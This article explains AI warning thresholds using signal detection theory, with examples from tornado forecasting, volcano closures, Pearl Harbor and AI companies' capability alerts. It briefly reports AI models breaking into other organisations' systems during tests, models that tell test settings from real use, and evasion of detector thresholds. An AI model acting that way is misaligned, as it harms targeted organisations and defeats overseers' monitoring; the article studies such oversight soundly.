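# False alarms, missed warnings and warning fatigue in monitoring AI

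## What counts as a warning about AI, and how a warning can be wrong

A warning about artificial intelligence is a statement, meant to get other people to act, that an AI system has become dangerous or may soon be. Such warnings come from companies that build AI, government institutes, outside researchers and employees who have resigned. All of them work from ambiguous evidence and must decide how much is enough. If they warn on weak evidence, they will often be wrong, but if they wait for strong evidence, they will sometimes be too late. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly, so a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for proof may leave people exposed.

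In August 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing an unreleased model named Astra. Over a few days, the results pointed to a large advance in programming and cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model's hacking ability is Critical under the company's rules if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal. Because the tests were unfinished, Astra might have reached that level or might merely have done well on the first tests.

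Within a day of concluding that they could not rule out the Critical level, OpenAI's staff said so in public, without waiting to learn more. They also paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company told the White House it planned to delay the release. If Astra had turned out to be less capable, OpenAI would have delayed the release for little benefit. But if the model really was dangerous, silence would have left people working with it under controls meant for weaker models.

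Further tests settled the question on September 1. Astra had a perfect score on a benchmark of writing attacks for known software flaws, but the testers worried that its training data might have included the answers. So they built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better than its predecessor on this version and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that Astra meets the Critical threshold, the first model the company has classified at that level.

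The wording of the August notice, "We cannot rule it out", sets a low threshold (the strength of evidence at which someone raises an alarm). The warner speaks when the evidence fails to exclude danger, without waiting for evidence that establishes it. Other companies have used the same standard. Bengio and colleagues recount that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons.

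### Four kinds of warning

The Astra notice is an example of the most formal kind of AI warning, a test result that crosses a line the company set beforehand. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and sets an alert threshold below each one, leaving a gap as a safety buffer. A model that crosses an alert threshold may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Staff then work out how close the model is and draw up a response. If they judge the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, the response may include moving the alert threshold.

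A break in a trend gives a warning even when no threshold has been set. Bengio and colleagues note that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Another threefold rise would continue the trend and bring the figure to about ninety minutes. A rise to six hours would suggest that the trend had changed, though it might also be a measurement fluke. Under Google's rules, staff may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if progress speeds up so much that the buffer no longer looks adequate.

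Incident reports describe something that has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had broken into three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. There is no doubt that these events happened, but it is unclear what they mean. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) notes that people had switched off some guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, which makes it harder to judge what the models would do in ordinary use.

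Insiders also give warnings in public statements. The same article reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies gave more time to safeguards. Two former safety researchers at Anthropic had voiced their own fears days earlier. Insiders can draw on knowledge that no test captures, but listeners have to trust their judgement, often without seeing the evidence behind it.

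### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections

Any of these warnings can be right or wrong, and so can a decision to stay silent, which makes four possible outcomes. In signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions, the "signal" is evidence produced by the thing one is watching for, and "noise" is similar-looking evidence produced by anything else. WISE's *Signal Detection*, an online tutorial, gives the example of a person who sees a half-familiar face in a coffee shop and may embarrass himself by greeting a stranger or offend a friend by saying nothing.

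| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| Someone warned | Hit: OpenAI announces that Astra may have reached the Critical level, and later tests confirm it. | False alarm: Google's Gemini 3 Pro trips the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and the next model still falls short of the critical level. |
| No one warned | Miss: an AI agent breaks into another company's systems during a test run that no monitor covers. | Correct rejection: Google raises no alert over Gemini 3.1 Pro and weapons of mass destruction, and the model does lack the critical ability. |

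The two Gemini entries come from Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), and the false alarm is debatable. Google intends its alert to go off early, so its staff could fairly say the safety buffer worked as intended. The episode is a false alarm only if the alert amounts to a forecast that a model will reach the critical level before the next assessment. Weather services have the same problem classifying warnings for storms that nearly happen. *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on American tornado warnings, argues that the official measures misstate both the number of real false alarms and the skill of the forecasters.

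The miss in the table is a general case, but OpenAI's monitoring has had the gap it describes. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier monitoring concentrated on the work it thought riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. The newer rules strongly favour caution. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the responsible teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the flag is false.

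Misses are harder to identify than false alarms. Critics can go back to a false alarm because it has a date and an author, but a miss looks exactly like a correct rejection until something goes wrong. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly tell test settings from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected in testing. Outsiders are poorly placed to catch the error. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time, and argue that wider access would reduce misses. Even the Astra hit rests on the judgement of the company that wrote the threshold and reported the tests. Any public record of AI warnings will therefore tend to contain most of the false alarms and an unknown fraction of the misses.

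### Why most alarms about rare events are false

The share of alarms that are false depends on both the quality of the detector and the base rate, which is how often the event occurs among the occasions examined. Suppose a monitoring team examines 1,000 occasions, of which 20 involve real danger. Its detector catches 19 of the 20 and wrongly flags only one in twenty of the 980 harmless occasions, or 49. The team gets 68 alarms, and 49 of them, or 72%, are false. The detector is good and working properly, but most of its alarms are false because harmless occasions far outnumber dangerous ones.

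The same detector gives very different results when the danger is rarer or more common.

| Real dangers per 1,000 occasions | Hits | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 2 | about 50 | 96% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 72% |
| 200 | 190 | 40 | 17% |

A famous set of real forecasts comes close to the middle row. In 1884 the American meteorologist John Finley published the results of his tornado forecasts. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, gives his record as 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct rejections. Tornadoes occurred on about 18 of every 1,000 occasions. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, but a critic pointed out that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time, despite being useless. When a danger is rare, a forecaster who never warns of it can have a higher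 overall accuracy than one who gives useful warnings.

The same arithmetic applies to AI companies' routine checks. According to the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, Google's reviewers found that the overwhelming majority of the apparent safety failures flagged by automated tests were false positives or not egregious. OpenAI told future users of Astra to expect its monitors to interrupt some legitimate work. Nobody knows the base rate for the larger dangers. It depends on the unit being counted, since serious trouble may be very rare among single actions by an AI agent and much less rare among new frontier models. The rate can also change over time. If each generation of models is more capable than the last, a record of false alarms from the weaker generations will understate the chance that the next alarm is real.

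### Two measures with nearly the same name

People often confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. The rate is the share of non-events that set off an alarm, which in the example of 1,000 occasions is 49 out of 980, or 5%. The ratio is the share of alarms that no event follows, which in the same example is 49 out of 68, or 72%. For Finley's tornado forecasts, the rate was under 3% and the ratio was also 72%. Someone defending a warning system can therefore quote the rate and someone attacking it can quote the ratio, and both will be accurate.

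EUMeTrain's *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)*, a training page for forecasters, distinguishes the false alarm ratio from the false alarm rate, but specialists sometimes confuse them. *False alarms and close calls* gives the "false alarm rate" of American tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76 and explains that only one warning in four came true, so the figure is a false alarm ratio. *Corrigendum* (2009), a correction subtitled "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?", explains that an earlier article by the same researchers had reversed the usual layout of the two-by-two table.

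The choice of measure also affects behaviour. EUMeTrain points out that forecasters can lower the false alarm ratio by predicting the event less often, but they then risk missing more real events. If critics judged an AI company or institute only by the share of its warnings that came true, it could also improve its score by warning less often. Moving the threshold for a warning reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Only a more sensitive detector, one that separates signal from noise better, can reduce both.

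### False alarms, lies and fatigue

People usually compare someone whose warnings have lost credibility to the shepherd boy in Aesop's fable. The boy repeatedly tricks the villagers into running to save his flock from a wolf. When a real wolf comes and he calls again, they think it is another trick, and the wolf eats the sheep. The moral in the Greek version is about liars.

That makes the fable a poor model for most warnings. The boy called when he knew there was no wolf, so his calls carried no information about wolves, and the villagers were right to conclude this. Finley's alarms were false almost three times out of four, yet they carried a good deal of information. A tornado followed 28 of his 100 alarms and only 23 of his 2,703 forecasts of no tornado, so a tornado was about thirty times as likely after an alarm as after a forecast of no tornado. A listener who treated Finley like the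 boy would have lost that information. A false alarm differs from a lie in what the warner believed at the time. OpenAI described its August results as preliminary, and if Astra had fallen short, the notice would have been mistaken in a way its wording allowed for. Sincerity does not settle everything, since a person can believe a warning and also profit from it.

The cry-wolf effect, named after the fable, is a fall in trust or compliance caused by earlier false alarms. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) uses the term in this sense. Warning fatigue is a fall in response caused by the number of warnings, whether or not they were false. A town that gets thirty accurate flood warnings in a winter may tire of them while still trusting the forecaster, so it needs fewer warnings or less demanding ones. If a town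 gets only two warnings and both are wrong, its residents may doubt the forecaster without being tired of warnings, and they need more accurate ones.

Writers on disasters often treat the two as the same thing. *Warning Fatigue* (Mackie, 2013), a doctoral thesis on Australian bushfires, introduces them as names for one phenomenon that comes from being "over-warned". Bushfire CRC's *Psychological preparedness for bushfires* reports that the thesis found fatigue was highest at the beginning of the fire season and fell as the season went on. This does not fit a simple account in which people tire of warnings over time.

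### The dispute over when to warn

People who accept these distinctions still disagree about how to give and judge warnings. Some hold that those who watch AI should warn early and often, because a missed danger could do far more harm than many false alarms. Others would warn rarely, because they think each false alarm makes people less likely to trust a later, more serious warning. Still others are suspicious of the speaker's motives and give little weight to warnings from people who stand to gain. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) notes that the companies' own warnings raised the question of what they have to gain. Some would replace the all-or-nothing alarm with a probability and let each listener decide when to act.

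Part of this disagreement is about values, which no experiment can settle. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which discusses when a company should have to undergo an outside audit, observes that some people would rather accept burdensome audits of harmless systems, while others would rather accept weak scrutiny of dangerous ones.

Much of the disagreement is about facts, and the most contested question is whether false alarms make people stop responding. *‘Deaf Ears’*, a conference paper on disaster communication, reports that officials may delay or soften warnings for fear of tiring the public, although disaster theorists regard that fear as a myth. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), on experiments at the University of Washington, says the evidence had remained unclear despite wide discussion. The case for warning rarely depends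 heavily on the answer. Whether to warn early depends more on whether anyone can tell a real jump in AI progress from noise while there is still time to act, and on whether test results show what a model can do. Whether institutions punish a false alarm more than a miss matters to every view, because it affects which warnings the public hears. It is also unclear how anyone could later check a warning that people heeded. For example, OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards before release. If nobody ever uses the model for a serious attack, that may be because the safeguards worked or because no attack was coming.

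## How signal detection theory sets an alarm threshold

Everyone who issues warnings has a threshold for doing so, even if they have never thought about it. Signal detection theory can be used to work out where that threshold should be, given how common the danger is, how good the evidence is and how bad each kind of mistake would be. The theory grew out of work on radar, whose operators had to decide whether a faint echo came from an aircraft. During the Second World War, researchers plotted hit rates and false alarm rates against the threshold. They began plotting the two rates against each other only after the war, according to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025).

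*Statistical Decision Theory* recounts that groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Michigan both developed the mathematics in the early 1950s. At Michigan, Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out how an ideal detector would behave, with W. C. Fox joining them on a 1954 paper. Acoustics Today (2021) credits their colleague Wilson Tanner with applying the idea to the human senses. *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) examined how people detect a faint light against a lit background. *The human use of information*, by the same pair in the same year, reported two experiments in which observers tended towards the choices with the highest average gain. David Green and John Swets published a standard textbook on the theory in 1966, and the theory later spread to medicine and machine learning.

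### Two overlapping curves

The theory assumes that evidence varies even when its source stays the same. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) traces this idea to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that random noise in the nervous system makes the same weight feel slightly heavier or lighter each time a person lifts it.

Suppose a team that tests AI models condenses everything it knows about a model into one score, with higher scores meaning stronger evidence of a dangerous ability. The scores of harmless models form a bell curve, which the team can scale to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of dangerous models form a second bell curve of the same width, further to the right. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is the detector's sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the score cannot be used to tell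 dangerous models from harmless ones. If d′ is 1.5, the curves overlap a good deal, and some harmless models will score higher than some dangerous ones.

The team raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds its threshold. The hit rate is the share of the dangerous curve to the right of the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the same share of the harmless curve. Anyone who knows both rates can calculate d′ by converting each into standard deviations and subtracting the second from the first. Finley's tornado forecasts had a hit rate of 55% and a false alarm rate of 2.6%, which gives a d′ of about 2.1.

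Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for d′ because it also depends on how willing someone is to say yes. Wixted imagines two people trying to recognise faces they saw earlier. One correctly recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly recognises 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also half of the new ones. Both have a d′ of 2.0, so they are equally good at telling old faces from new, but the second person is more willing to say yes. If the test has equal numbers of old and new faces, the first person is right 84% of the time and the second only 74%. Similarly, an institute that raises many false alarms about AI may be as good at telling dangerous models from harmless ones as an institute that raises few.

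Real detectors are seldom very sensitive. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, a report by Scurich, John and Burns, lists published d′ values of about 1.0 for tornado forecasts, 1.5 for forecasts of rain in Chicago and 2.0 for a common prostate cancer test. Values of 3 or more are rare. The detector in the earlier example of 1,000 occasions has a d′ of about 3.3, which is higher than most real detectors would achieve.

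The figure also depends on which occasions people count. If a forecaster's record includes many days when nobody would expect a tornado, the false alarm rate falls and d′ rises without any gain in skill. An AI company could make its monitoring system look better in the same way by testing it on thousands of obviously harmless conversations.

### The ROC curve

Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. With a d′ of 1.5, a strict threshold of 2 produces false alarms on 2% of harmless occasions but catches only 31% of real dangers. A threshold of 0.75, midway between the two centres, catches 77% but produces false alarms on 23%. A threshold of 0 catches 93% but produces false alarms on half of harmless occasions. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detector's hit rate against its false alarm rate for every possible threshold.

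Changing the threshold only moves a team along the same curve, so to catch more real dangers without more false alarms, it needs a better detector, which has a higher curve. With a d′ of 3, a team that accepts false alarms on 2% of harmless occasions catches 84% of real dangers, compared with 31% with the weaker detector.

The area under the curve is another measure of the detector's quality. Landy proves in *Signal Detection Theory* that it equals the chance that a randomly chosen real danger scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. That chance is 50% for guesswork, about 86% for a d′ of 1.5 and about 98% for a d′ of 3. Wixted recommends the area for practical work because it does not require the evidence to form two bell curves of equal width, and real evidence often doesn't.

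### Deriving the best threshold

To choose an operating point on the ROC curve, a team also needs to know how often danger occurs and how bad each kind of error is. Let F be how much worse a false alarm is than staying silent on a harmless occasion, and let M be how much worse a miss is than warning of a real danger. Let P be the probability that the danger is real, given the score the team has just seen.

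An alarm does unnecessary harm only if the danger is not real, so its expected cost is (1 − P) × F. Silence does harm only if the danger is real, so its expected cost is P × M. The team should raise the alarm when silence would cost more:

P / (1 − P) > F / M

If a miss is 100 times as costly as a false alarm, this means raising the alarm whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%. (Forecasters use a close relative of this, the cost-loss rule.)

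The next step is to find P. By Bayes' rule, the odds of danger after seeing the score equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the score would be if the danger were real than if it were not. On the graph, this is the height of the dangerous curve at that score divided by the height of the harmless one. The odds beforehand are p / (1 − p), where p is the base rate. Substituting and rearranging gives the optimal rule:

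**Raise the alarm if the likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)**

The right-hand side is usually written β. With two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score, so the rule is equivalent to a single threshold on the score. Landy shows that this threshold is at d′/2 + (ln β)/d′, measured from the centre of the harmless curve. The first term is the midpoint between the two curves. The second raises the threshold when danger is rare or false alarms have serious consequences, and lowers it when danger is common or misses have serious consequences.

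If nobody could do anything about a danger, a hit would be no better than a miss, so M would be zero. No evidence would then justify an alarm that had any downside.

### A worked example

Suppose that 2% of occasions involve real danger, d′ is 1.5 and a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm. Then β is 49 × 1/100, or 0.49, and the best threshold is about 0.27. Out of 1,000 occasions, the detector catches about 18 of the 20 real dangers and raises about 384 false alarms.

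| Detector and costs | Best threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1.5, a miss costs 100 times as much | 0.27 | 89% | 39% | about 22 |
| d′ = 1.5, both errors cost the same | 3.34 | 3% | 0.04% | about 0.6 |
| d′ = 3, a miss costs 100 times as much | 1.26 | 96% | 10% | about 5 |

Under these assumptions, any other threshold would do more harm, even though 22 false alarms for every true one make the system look broken. If a false alarm does one unit of harm, the errors at this threshold do about 604 units in total, compared with 2,000 if the system never raised an alarm and 980 if it raised one every time.

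Because β is below 1, the team should raise the alarm even when the evidence points mildly towards safety. The 2% base rate is already above the 1% probability at which an alarm is worthwhile, so the team needs reassuring evidence before it can stay silent. OpenAI applied this standard to Astra when it said it could not rule out the Critical level. The arithmetic supports the standard when misses are this harmful and danger is this common, but not for every danger.

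If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best policy is almost never to raise an alarm, and the detector is hardly worth having. Two people who agree about the evidence and the base rate but weigh the two errors differently could therefore choose very different thresholds, one catching 89% of real dangers and the other 3%. Improving the detector reduces the total cost more than changing the threshold can. Doubling d′ to 3 cuts the total from 604 units to about 184, with fewer misses and fewer false alarms.

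In experiments, according to Landy, people usually move their threshold in the right direction when the penalties for errors or the base rates change, but not far enough to reach the best one. They do especially badly when one outcome is much rarer than the other, as is usual when watching for disasters.

### Keeping score in intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies must warn of rare dangers on ambiguous evidence. *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, a chapter by the psychologist McClelland (2011) for the US National Academies, proposes that they use the theory to measure their own accuracy. The public judges them mostly on a few spectacular errors, such as missing the September 11, 2001 attacks and wrongly claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. They get no credit for the many times they were right to stay quiet. Agencies also can't tell from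 a handful of famous cases whether a new method of analysis works.

McClelland proposes that analysts attach a probability or a category to each prediction, and that researchers later compare the predictions with events. The resulting d′ would measure an analyst's skill separately from their readiness to raise an alarm. McClelland also thinks signal detection theory could help agencies explain to politicians why a system that looks for terrorists among airline passengers must produce many false alarms for each terrorist it finds.

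The evidence that tracking results improves performance comes from other fields. Dutch weather forecasters who got feedback on a year of probability forecasts did markedly better in the second year, though they also had a year's more practice by then. In the 1990s, bloodstream infections fell by 31% to 43% in the intensive care units of American hospitals that joined a shared reporting scheme. Those hospitals had volunteered, and preventing infections is a different task from predicting events. Weather forecasters also learn quickly whether it rained, but an analyst may never learn whether a foreign government abandoned a plan or never had one.

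McClelland also suggests that a notorious error of one kind makes people more prone to the other. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the USS Stark, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, and killed 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the aircraft but had not judged it hostile. Fourteen months later, the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Experiments have shown that people change their thresholds when the consequences of errors change, so it is plausible that the first disaster contributed to the second. But two incidents cannot establish that link, and McClelland presents it only as likely.

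McClelland writes that analysts who track terrorists came to fear misses most, while after Iraq, those who assess foreign weapons came to fear exaggeration. A single government may then have two very different alarm thresholds, with neither chosen by weighing the harm to the public.

### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

The American strategist Roberta Wohlstetter brought the language of signals and noise into the study of surprise attacks. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), she examined how Japan surprised the United States in December 1941 even though American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes. The signals included decoded cables and ship movements (Los Angeles Times, *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*). The noise was a mass of conflicting or mistaken information. Some intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines as the target (History News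 Network, *Roberta Wohlstetter*).

Wohlstetter concluded that the United States had enough relevant materials but also "a plethora of irrelevant ones" (quoted in Zarate and Sokolski, *Nuclear Heuristics*, 2009). Messages that later looked like unmistakable warnings of an air attack on Hawaii were ambiguous at the time, and some were inconsistent with such an attack.

In signal detection terms, this is mainly a problem of low d′. A lower threshold would have produced a warning for Hawaii, but probably also warnings for the other suspected targets. Thomas Schelling, the economist who wrote the book's foreword, also saw a problem with the threshold. He remarked that people cannot rise to an occasion until they are sure it is the occasion, by which time it is usually too late (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

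Pearl Harbor also fits the two-curve picture imperfectly, because whether a report was signal or noise depended on the question. Japan attacked the Philippines within hours of Hawaii, so a report about the Philippines was a signal to someone asking whether war was near but noise to someone asking about Hawaii. A detector's d′ therefore describes its performance on a particular question. People monitoring AI may be able to tell that a model is unusually capable long before they can tell whether the main risk is hacking, biological weapons or something they have not tested for.

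Investigators who know what happened can pick out the relevant messages, so they will overestimate how distinct the signal was from the noise at the time. A fairer test would use only judgements that analysts recorded before the event.

### Where the theory strains

The theory works best in a laboratory, where an observer makes hundreds of similar judgements and the experimenter knows the right answer to each. Warnings about war or AI lack most of these advantages, but some parts of the theory still apply.

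Nobody can measure a hit rate for an event that has never happened, and a few events give only a poor estimate. A detector that misses half of all dangers would still catch three out of three one time in eight, so an institute with that record may not be reliable. The likelihood ratio is useful even for something that will happen only once, because a team can still ask how much more probable its evidence would be if the danger were real than if it were not. By this measure, Astra's success on newly disclosed flaws was stronger evidence than its perfect score on the older benchmark, because a model that had seen the benchmark's answers could also have got a perfect score. Teams can also measure d′ on smaller events that recur, such as attempts by AI agents to get around security controls, though skill at spotting these may not carry over to larger dangers.

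Uncertainty about the base rate is more harmful when the detector is weak. The table below gives the rates at the best threshold, still assuming that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Base rate | d′ = 1.5: hits | d′ = 1.5: false alarms | d′ = 3: hits | d′ = 3: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 37% | 3% | 83% | 2% |
| 2% | 89% | 39% | 96% | 10% |
| 20% | nearly 100% | 92% | 99% | 33% |

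With the weaker detector, someone who thinks danger is very rare would accept missing most of it, while someone who thinks it is common would raise an alarm almost every time. With the better detector, both would catch more than 80% of real dangers. So people have a shared reason to pay for better tests even if they cannot agree on how common AI disasters are. They can also compare detectors without agreeing on this, since the ROC curve does not depend on the base rate. When people know only roughly which threshold is right, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* recommends scoring forecasts over a limited range of thresholds.

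Disputes about the relative severity of the two errors are harder to settle because they are partly about values. Scurich and colleagues call the acceptable trade-off between the errors an inherently subjective judgement. But the formula can be used to work out what people are assuming. If Finley's evidence followed two bell curves and his threshold was the best one for his purposes, his record implies that he considered a missed tornado about eight times as bad as a false alarm. People with different assumptions can also agree on a threshold, because the base rate and the severity of the errors matter only in combination. Someone who thinks a danger is ten times rarer than a colleague does, but ten times worse, should choose almost the same threshold.

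Officials can fix one error rate in advance instead of stating how bad each kind of error is, but this only hides the trade-off. With a d′ of 1.0, holding one error rate to 1% raises the other to about 90%.

An adversary who learns where the threshold lies can try to stay just below it. Past measurements of d′ are then too optimistic, because they come from people who were not trying to evade that detector. A model that can tell when testers are watching poses a similar problem. Scurich and colleagues describe a partial answer from American airport security, which randomises who gets faster screening. A passenger with a low-risk score has a high chance of faster screening but no guarantee, so a terrorist cannot rely on getting it. However, randomising treats some ordinary passengers less suitably than a fixed threshold would. Testers can also have colleagues attack the detector and measure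 d′ on those attempts.

The basic theory assumes that all the evidence is in before anyone decides. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* describes how, in practice, an analyst must choose between warning now and waiting to learn more. Likelihood ratios can still help, because the analyst can multiply the ratios from independent findings. If the base rate is 2%, two independent findings that are each five times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't raise the probability of danger to about 34%. The formula for a single decision leaves out the harm that delay can cause, so accounting for it requires a sequential version of the theory.

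The most serious complication arises when responding to one alarm changes what responding to the next can achieve. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, modelled an animal that must repeatedly decide whether to flee from a possible predator or keep feeding. Fleeing uses up its energy reserves, and it starves if they run out. The standard formula implies that the animal should flee more readily when predators are more common. In the model, it should often flee less readily, because it would starve if it fled from every hint of danger, and if it flees today it must still feed among the same predators tomorrow. The formula's prediction holds if fleeing does not deplete the reserves, or if the danger is likely to pass soon.

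Public trust may work like those reserves if each false alarm uses some of it up. A warner could allow for this by adding the expected loss of future responses to F, the cost of a false alarm, which would raise the best threshold. The size of that addition depends on how much false alarms reduce people's willingness to respond, which can't be estimated from the model of a hungry animal.

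## The case for warning early and often

People who want early and frequent warnings about AI think avoiding one disaster is worth many false alarms. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for working out how many false alarms to accept.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that a precaution costs C, whether or not the danger turns out to be real, and that it prevents a loss of L if the danger is real. Anyone who takes the precaution pays C. Anyone who doesn't faces an expected loss of p × L, where p is the probability of danger. A warning is therefore worth giving when:

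p > C / L

The right-hand side is the cost-loss ratio. This rule restates the signal detection rule in different terms. A false alarm wastes C, so F equals C. A miss results in a loss of L, while a hit requires spending only C, so M equals L − C. Substituting these into the earlier formula gives the same threshold, C/L. Meteorologists have analysed forecasts this way since at least 1922, when Anders Ångström wrote about it.

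In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) apply the rule to Aesop's fable. They suppose that six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to help the boy, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. C is $60 and L is $600, so an honest boy should call whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. His false alarm ratio could be as high as 90%, but only if the chance was barely above 10% every time he called. If his estimates were reliable and spread evenly between 0% and 100%, then 45% of his calls would be false.

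The villagers in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" gave up at a false alarm ratio of about 67%, or two false calls out of three. If each response cost $60, answering all three calls would have cost them $180 and saved $600 worth of sheep.

### The fear of crying wolf

If a disaster would do a hundred times as much harm as the response, responding is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%, and even 99 false alarms for each real event would break even. Some people who worry about AI conclude that their colleagues are much too afraid of raising false alarms. People who defend AI safety researchers by denying that they raised a false alarm about an early GPT model accept that a single unfulfilled warning would be an embarrassment. If a researcher warns of a 2% chance of disaster and the estimate is right, nothing will happen 49 times out of 50. If audiences ridicule all 49 warnings, researchers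 will soon warn only about dangers that are nearly certain, when it may be too late to prevent them.

However, the figure of 99 false alarms per true alarm applies only to the weakest alarm worth raising, one with a 1% chance of being right. Most alarms should rest on better evidence, and a system that averaged 99 would have no net benefit. In the earlier worked example, with almost the same costs, the figure was about 22.

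### Forty false alarms at Mount Ontake

Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, calculated what would have happened at five volcanoes if officials had taken precautions whenever a machine-learning model's score passed a given threshold. The model converts seismic readings into a score between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of an eruption within 48 hours.

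The eruption of Mount Ontake in Japan killed 63 people in 2014. The researchers put the cost of closing the mountain at $1 million a day and the loss from the eruption at $400 million. With a threshold of 0.8, the model would have raised 40 false alarms but also caught the eruption. Closing the mountain for a day after each false alarm would have cost $40 million, a tenth of the loss from the eruption, so losses would have fallen by about 90%. At Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, a threshold of 0.6 would have reduced costs by 36% over about a decade.

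These results support tolerating false alarms, but they also show that a threshold can be too low. The forecasts for Whakaari were most valuable at a threshold of about 0.85 to 0.90. Below 0.5, frequent false alarms accounted for most of the cost, and above 0.9, missed eruptions did. The model's score ranks moments by danger and is only a proxy for probability, so a high score can correspond to a fairly low chance of an eruption. The threshold does not mean that officials should wait until an eruption is 85% likely, since the researchers' central estimates were about half a million dollars for a day's closure and $20 million for a missed eruption, a cost-loss ratio of around 2.5%.

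Ardid and colleagues could identify the best threshold only in hindsight, and they tested the Ontake forecast on a single eruption. They also assumed that people would always obey closures and that closures would remove all risk to life. At Mount Ruapehu, also in New Zealand, neither of the two eruptions in the period killed anyone, and by the end the forecasts had cost more than doing nothing. The estimated saving of over 40% there depends on disasters that might have happened but didn't. The researchers reply that a quiet period may be good luck, since an eruption during the ski season could have been much worse.

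### An alarm because Anthropic could not rule out the danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it designed for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 was that capable. But the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on relevant tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried, so Anthropic could no longer rule out the need for the safeguards.

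The precautions were less burdensome than withholding the model would have been. Anthropic used other AI models to monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. This added moderately to computing costs and inevitably blocked some legitimate requests. The company also strengthened its defences against theft of the model and kept the option of lifting the safeguards if they proved unnecessary. Anthropic expected its first attempt to have flaws and wanted to start fixing them before the safeguards became essential. A false alarm gives people this kind of practice, a benefit that the cost-loss rule leaves out.

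Anthropic defended the decision that September in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), which describes the danger as low-probability but high-impact. The cost-loss rule gives a low warning threshold for such dangers. In the company's trials, people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with access to Claude wrote much better plans than those with only the internet. However, a laboratory pilot with eight participants had found no evidence that Claude helped.

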